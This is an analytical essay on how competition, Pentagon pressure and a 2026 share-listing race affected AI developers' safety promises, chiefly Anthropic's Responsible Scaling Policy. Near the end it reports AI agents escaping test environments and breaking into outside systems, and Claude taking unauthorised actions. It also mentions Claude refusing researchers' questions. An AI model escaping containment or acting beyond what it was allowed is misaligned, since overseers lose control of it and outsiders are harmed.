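Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a security system. She called the evidence the government had submitted "slim." She found that the government had misapplied the law and had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, and she permanently blocked the broader measures.

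On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one against Anthropic on the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate or disrupt what the government buys, so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required bad intent.

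The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved Claude's refusals.

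The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander cannot plan around software that might refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a pro-Trump policy institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

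Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that no developer can keep a promise of safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic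 out of its contracts.

### Claude in the Maven targeting system

Anthropic's exceptions did not keep Claude out of targeting. After Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, and its Maven Smart System later used Claude. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), signed by Amnesty International and other organisations, cites an NBC investigation that found that Claude and Maven supported American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. The signatories concede that much about AI's precise role remains unclear. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war after the talks failed, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a CNBC report.

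According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A system in which a person approves each target is not fully autonomous, so Claude's use in Maven did not break the promise Anthropic was defending. Amnesty and the other signatories think this distinction offers little protection, because a person who must approve targets at such speed may only rubber-stamp them.

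Amodei's answer also raises a problem for human rights due diligence, which requires a company to track the harm its products do. A developer may be unable to do this when its model runs on a classified network. The joint statement concludes that companies that cannot prevent or reduce such harm should not sign military contracts. By that standard, Anthropic should not have signed one in the first place.

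### What Amnesty asked and what OpenAI answered

On 5 May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their human-rights policies on the military use of generative AI. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published *Global* (2026), a note on the exchange. The company was in litigation with the Pentagon and may have had legal reasons not to reply. It had publicly explained its two exceptions in terms of democratic values and reliability, not human-rights standards.

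OpenAI (2026) answered within a week. It wrote that the relevant question was "not whether AI will be used in conflict" but how to reduce harm and uphold human-rights standards when such use is increasingly unavoidable. It cited its three red lines, its bans on using its services for war crimes, torture or genocide, and its Model Spec, which names human rights among the principles that shape its models' answers. It said it would "work with the Department to remediate" if it found the Pentagon breaking the rules.

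This is more than Anthropic offered Amnesty, and it commits the company to rules that others can cite against it. But the answer describes controls on the customer. OpenAI did not mention a human rights impact assessment, any consultation with people whom military AI might harm, or a way for them to complain, all of which the UN Guiding Principles recommend. The argument that AI in war is unavoidable also treats the decision to supply the model as already settled.

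### Whether somebody else simply did the work

Refusing the work protects nobody if a less careful rival takes it instead, and much of the record supports this concern. Palantir took over Maven when Google withdrew in 2018. OpenAI signed within hours in 2026, Google signed two months later, and by 1 May the Pentagon had named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

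On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an incentive to praise the replacements, but nobody disputes that the switch happened. DOD continued to use AI for targeting, with models from other suppliers.

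Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms its replacements agreed to. OpenAI's and Google's contracts both address the two uses Anthropic had refused, though in weaker language. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits while the Pentagon was negotiating with their employers. OpenAI presents its red lines as its own, so it is unclear whether it would have insisted on them without Anthropic's dispute. The Pentagon also needed about seven months to replace Claude, in the middle of a war. Another company's departure would be less disruptive, because Michael's stated aim is now to use several models at once.

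Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company is responsible for its own part in a harm, even if a rival is willing to do the same thing. Whether a refusal prevents harm is a separate question from whether a company should refuse, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Government pressure and market pressure

Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed the figure. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. IBTimes UK puts the Pentagon's contracts with the big laboratories at up to $200 million each, so most of Anthropic's claimed loss must come from other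 customers.

Consumers rewarded Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal, Axios reports, and the company listed its shares in November. Downloads are a weak measure of support, since most are free and the publicity alone would have attracted some people. They do fit the view that customers restrain a developer when they can see what it does, since a front-page dispute with the Pentagon is much easier to see than a shortened safety test.

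The government did not cut Anthropic off completely. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted American public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding software flaws, through Amazon's government cloud. In May, Michael had treated an earlier Mythos model as a separate matter because it could find and repair such flaws.

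A customer exerts market pressure by moving to a rival, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could do so. Forbidding thousands of other firms to deal with a supplier, or threatening to compel it by law, is government pressure, which no ordinary customer could exert. Most of the evidence about Anthropic concerns government pressure, but the two kinds reinforced each other. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still have a comparable model because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to take its place. Without them, it would have had to accept Claude with two exceptions or go without a comparable model.

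OpenAI said it signed because the American military needs strong models and because it wanted to calm the dispute. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms. It has not said that competition was a reason, and the only evidence that it acted to take a rival's business is the unusually close timing.

The two decisions also go against the idea that dependence on investors weakens promises most. Google dropped its ban without a known threat, even though it did not need outside money. Anthropic did need it, but kept its exceptions and accepted the consequences. In the same weeks, however, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, limiting it to cases where the company has a significant lead.

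## Promises to hold back a dangerous model

On 24 February 2026, two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the document in which it had promised to stop work on models it could not make safe. The Seoul commitments require such frameworks, which consist of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release or stops training.

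Delay is the part that helps rivals most, so if competition weakens frameworks, it should weaken the rules on delay first.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic put its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but posed no significant risk of catastrophe, defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

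Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In a footnote, it said it might lower a model's level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It wrote that another model's catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government that year, Anthropic described the rules as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps their most notable part.

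Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then admit the danger and press the American government to regulate.

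Anthropic made two more changes shortly before its first model reached level 3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. On 14 May it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model.

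Later that month, Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards for the first time. A critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, drew on a TIME article reporting that the company's testers thought the new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's reasoning about insiders is plausible, but the company cited no new test results and relaxed the rule just before it would have applied to a product. The timing is the only evidence that the product caused the change.

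### What the new version kept

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". Stronger measures, such as security against the best-equipped foreign governments, are now recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

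Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It has promised no delay if one competitor with such a model cannot make that argument, or if Anthropic cannot tell.

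| Version | When Anthropic promised to wait | What a rival's conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever safeguards lagged behind a model's abilities | Nothing, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Only for a highly capable model, when no rival is close or all capable rivals are careful | The promise lapses if Anthropic's lead shrinks or one capable rival is careless |
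| April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | The same |

The new version changes Anthropic's starting point, so it is more than a franker statement of the 2024 exception, which already let the company lower its safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The old exception also applied only if another developer lacked equivalent safeguards, whereas the new text lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the rival is careful.

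Anthropic now decides whether to proceed based on whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, the same change Google had made to its AI principles a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision. If their case relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

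### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". This is the clearest evidence of the fourth grade in any of the cases, because Anthropic named rival developers' conduct as its reason for withdrawing an unconditional promise. Google had cited a contest between countries when it dropped its weapons pledge.

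The statement is limited evidence, though. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for expected pressure. It gave a safety reason, not a commercial one, but outsiders cannot separate the two motives because the decision protects both its research and its sales. The company did acknowledge that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

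In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that tests had been much less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic added that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security for a model "currently not possible".

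Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. If a company must stop work once it admits that a model is dangerous, its staff have a reason not to admit it. Removing that requirement could make the company's risk assessments more honest.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connects the rewrite with the Pentagon's threats that week. Only the timing supports this link. The policy does not deal with military contracts, the subject of the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms two days later. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* mentions that investors had recently valued the company at about $380 billion, but gives no evidence that they asked for the change.

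### Whether a lone pause would make anyone safer

The strength of Anthropic's defence depends on how much more careful the company is than its rivals. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, and that the careful one's system would have an 80% chance of being safe and the careless one's a 40% chance. The chance of a safe outcome is then 60%. If the careful developer drops out, it falls to 40%, so the pause does harm. But if the careful developer has to lower its system's chance of being safe to 50% to keep up, the overall chance is 45%, and staying in the race adds only 5 points. If it has to go down to 40%, staying in adds nothing.

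This example assumes that the rival does not respond to the pause. In Gan's model, the other developers also slow down somewhat, so a lone pause reduces the risk. But his developers are all equally careful, so a pause cannot give the lead to a less careful one. The two calculations differ mainly in whether they treat Anthropic's rivals as more reckless than Anthropic, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge impartially. Any developer that thinks it is the most careful can use the same argument to justify not pausing.

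A pause could also help by alarming governments. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. Anthropic replies that the evidence is too ambiguous to persuade anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's announcement that it will not wait alone may also matter, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes race only because they expect their rivals to. The announcement gives rivals a reason to expect a race. The company's promise to match careful rivals has the opposite effect, but only if all of them are careful.

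The argument implies a need for regulation, and Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to get it than its own reasoning required. Later that year, after a series of incidents with AI agents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei signed it and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

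### The critics' case

Many of the critics agree that Anthropic should not pause alone, but they object that it broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

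Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and each version was public. But Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from the stronger impression, because people relied on it when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that the company did nothing to correct it. He thinks the same happened with an earlier belief that Anthropic would not push forward the abilities of the most advanced models. His evidence is mostly other people's recollections of private conversations, but Hubinger's reply and the 2023 promise were both in writing.

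Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but he still expects the company to find a reason to go ahead whenever stopping is expensive. In a follow-up post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, quoted by Engadget, liked the new risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits rationalises one small step after another.

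Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's new policy rather negatively, particularly the loss of the promise to pause, but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they argue that an honest policy is better than one it would not follow. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses itself, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without also adopting the new reports.

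### OpenAI's clause about a careless rival

OpenAI had already tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines a "high" capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with that capability. Under the framework, the company's leaders can accept or reject the safety staff's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

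The announcement included an exception. "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards," OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI set four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

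OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, because a rival must have released something dangerous. They also stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, since each must stay more careful than the other. They do much less when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be more protective than none. The check on overall risk is also weak. Once a dangerous model is on the market, each further developer can say that its own model adds little risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether that is true.

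According to Fortune (2025), critics of the clause about rivals included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Fortune also reports that OpenAI had made its previously compulsory testing for the spread of disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. This change affects ordinary people's access to reliable information more directly than the clause does. OpenAI's announcement shows that the company wanted the option to weaken safeguards in response to competition, but not that competition had weakened any particular safeguard.

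### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and wrote that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, DeepMind's chief executive has since made the same point as Amodei, that one company cannot slow down without regulators' help. Meta published its first framework in February 2025 too, promising to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the danger. The word "uniquely" leaves room to argue that a model is acceptable because a rival's model can already do the same.

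Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, and Google and OpenAI added their own within six months. Anthropic then made most of its promise conditional. The companies may have copied each other's exceptions, as they had copied each other's frameworks, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, about six weeks after weakening its promise, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview showed a leap in hacking ability and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first.

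The February policy had no threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund had noticed the month before that Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations without explaining why. Anthropic was therefore more careful than its own rules required, but those rules had left out the danger that appeared almost immediately.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some customers' requests to a weaker model. The earlier restriction on Mythos-class models had delayed wider sales by about two months. Anthropic has published no estimate of what it lost.

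The limited release also had commercial advantages. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power, and the programme gave access to organisations that could become large customers. The release also helped with the government, since the Pentagon's Emil Michael treated Mythos as a separate matter while he was moving other work off Claude. These benefits do not show that Anthropic's fear was insincere. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

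A developer that far ahead can wait two months without losing its position, and the race models predict restraint in that situation. The Mythos decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales for safety while it leads, but little evidence of what it would do with a competitor a few weeks behind.

### When models came near the limits

Anthropic's experience with level 3 partly supports its frameworks. In May 2025, the company could not determine whether its model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It says it developed better filters because the policy required them, and that the cost was reasonable.

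The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been harder to use. It matters most because it defines the "highly capable" models to which both promises of delay apply. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, a model has not crossed the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For example, if AI tools doubled researchers' output while a decline in other sources of progress halved it, the pace would be unchanged and neither promise would apply, even though the work would now depend heavily on AI.

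Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. That is reasonable, but the company changed the threshold while its models were improving quickly, and it has an obvious interest in one they have not crossed. Other revisions were stricter. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

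One of the non-binding goals has also produced results. Anthropic aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of bypassing its filters for biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' attempts. Anthropic judged its own success, but the result suggests that a developer can do such work without the threat of a pause.

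In November, shortly before its shares went on sale, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Swedish summary, written by AI and checked by an editor, adds that Tegmark's institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

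The year's halts came more from incidents than from thresholds. Anthropic had argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, but it stopped some training in the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). On 30 November it also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its published promises about competitors did not clearly require this, since OpenAI was close behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, presents its voluntary steps alongside proposals for a law that would bind everyone. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant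 sacrifice to itself, but by early December the pause in releases had lasted only days.

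## The race to the stock market in 2026

Eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, and OpenAI had filed for a listing and then postponed it. The year 2026 is a good time to study whether investors' expectations weaken developers' promises, because all three companies had to win over investors while prices were high, and AI shares then fell sharply.

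### What a boom and a bust should do to safety work

When share prices rise, a developer has a reason to launch products early and try to increase usage, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can also raise money easily, so it can afford more safety staff, outside testers and delays. When prices fall, it has less cash and may cut teams that bring in no revenue. But it may also have to buy less computing power, which slows the race. Gan's model predicts a much slower race between two developers than between three, so a crash that put one company out of business could slow the others, even if they also cut their safety teams.

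The better evidence that a bubble affected a company's commitments would be that the company moved up a release for a share sale, or dismissed safety staff after prices fell. Showing that it was careless in a boom or careful in a slump is not enough, because a bubble could either weaken or strengthen its commitments.

Several technology companies cut their ethics and human-rights teams during the last downturn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell by about a third in 2022. That September, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harm in its products, and said that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November, Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, dismissed about half its staff, including its human-rights team and nearly all of the group that studied bias in its algorithms. In March 2023, Microsoft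 dismissed the last members of its Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

Microsoft's decision is the best documented. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, left it with seven. In a meeting recording from that month, which Platformer obtained, an executive explaining the reorganisation said that pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very, very high". This is third-grade evidence that speed mattered. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, and said it was spending more on such work overall.

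The cuts at Meta and Twitter also came before ChatGPT, so a race between chatbots cannot explain them. A falling market explains Meta's cuts fairly well. Musk's purchase had left Twitter with heavy debt, but he also disliked much of what its ethics staff did. These cuts support the prediction that companies cut ethics staff when money is tight, though nobody knows how much harm the dismissed staff would have prevented.

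### Valuations, spending and the fall in November

By autumn 2026, three companies that build chatbots, or own a company that does, had reached or were seeking valuations above $1 trillion.

| Company | Position | Money | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listed in June | Raised about $86 billion | About $1.95 trillion in mid-November |
| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November | Raised $81.3 billion | About $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day |
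| OpenAI | Still private | Sought at least $30 billion in September | About $1.4 trillion, if investors agreed |

The figures for the listed companies come from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and OpenAI's come from Raj's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (2026). SpaceX also makes rockets, so only part of its value depends on AI. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, and Anthropic at about $380 billion in February 2026.

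Developers and their suppliers have committed even larger sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, according to Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

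Investors lost some of their confidence in November. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). It was slightly lower on 4 December, according to Xinhua. Reuters attributed the November fall to doubts about financing and the return on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a personal scandal, which unsettled investors but had little to do with AI's earnings. So far the decline is much smaller than the one in 2022.

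Anthropic's accounts can be used to argue for or against a bubble, because the company's valuation is reasonable if growth continues and far too high if growth soon stops. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That rate amounts to $68 billion a year, and investors valued the company at about 26 times that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which he found disappointing. Four more quarters at that pace would bring the ratio down to about six if the valuation stayed the same.

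Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but the business itself took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. According to Mowshowitz, the loss came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, which became more costly on paper as the share price rose.

The commitments to suppliers are a greater danger. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power. That is more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and it goes to the owner of a competitor. SpaceX supplies Nvidia chips under the contract, and Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic, so some of Nvidia's money may return to it as sales.

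Gavin Ezekowitz, chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, sees the November fall as a sign of health. He told Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, that investors may be moving on from companies that supply computing power "at any cost" to those that produce results with it. He also expects Anthropic to win a large part of the market, so he may not be a neutral judge. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason for more caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, developers could build much better models and still earn money too slowly to cover their fixed bills.

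### June: two share filings and two warnings

On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator. Three days later it published an essay warning that it was on a path towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors, and said the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week after that, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they too aimed to build an "automated AI researcher", and that a global body should be able to slow development if necessary. OpenAI announced its own share filing the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

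In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) points out that both companies also released their most powerful models in the same fortnight and offered developers free tools. To critics, this looked like hypocrisy or advertising. An AI that can soon build its successor is frightening, but also very valuable to its owner.

There are innocent explanations for the warnings. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a known risk, so a developer that believes its product is dangerous is wise to say so before selling shares. The warnings may also have deterred some investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a wider purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status alone could lead some investors to pay less.

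Both companies were asking for a slowdown that would apply to everybody, and neither had promised to slow down alone, so asking required no sacrifice. The June warnings are therefore consistent with a race in which every company would like to go slower. But they came so close to the filings, and to so many other announcements, that their timing does not establish the companies' motive.

### The summer's incidents and OpenAI's pauses

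In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators agree that OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for weeks and that more than 1,200 agents were involved. Anthropic at first thought the incident proved its own approach was safer. By the end of the month it had to disclose that its models had also attacked outside companies during tests, because Anthropic and a testing partner had accidentally left them connected to the internet.

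In both cases the usual safeguards were off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" them, and that Anthropic said its models had run without the monitoring it uses for the public versions. Testers have a good reason to do this, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests also hides what the model can do. But running without safeguards makes the closed environment much more important, and that environment failed at both companies.

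Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that missing safeguards and too little red-teaming were "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, but did not say which. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had been right about the test in India, said on a podcast that the companies were "moving fast and breaking things" to gain market share. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he had not seen this himself. Haste and ordinary carelessness are both plausible causes of a badly sealed test environment, but no published document or witness account shows that a deadline played a part.

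On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In the same month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses fit poorly with the simplest version of the bubble theory. In September, OpenAI stopped its most valuable research while it was trying to raise at least $30 billion. Anthropic, its closest rival, released Claude Opus 5.5 during that pause, on 22 September. However, the two pauses lasted less than a month in total, and both followed a public scandal about OpenAI's loss of control. A third escape would probably have damaged investors' confidence in the company more than eleven days without training.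 The pauses, like the objections of OpenAI's investors to erotic chat, show that pressure from investors does not always favour speed.

### The September call to slow down

Some of the people with the most to gain from a high share price were arguing against rapid AI development. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that his employer and its competitors were building tools that could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival.

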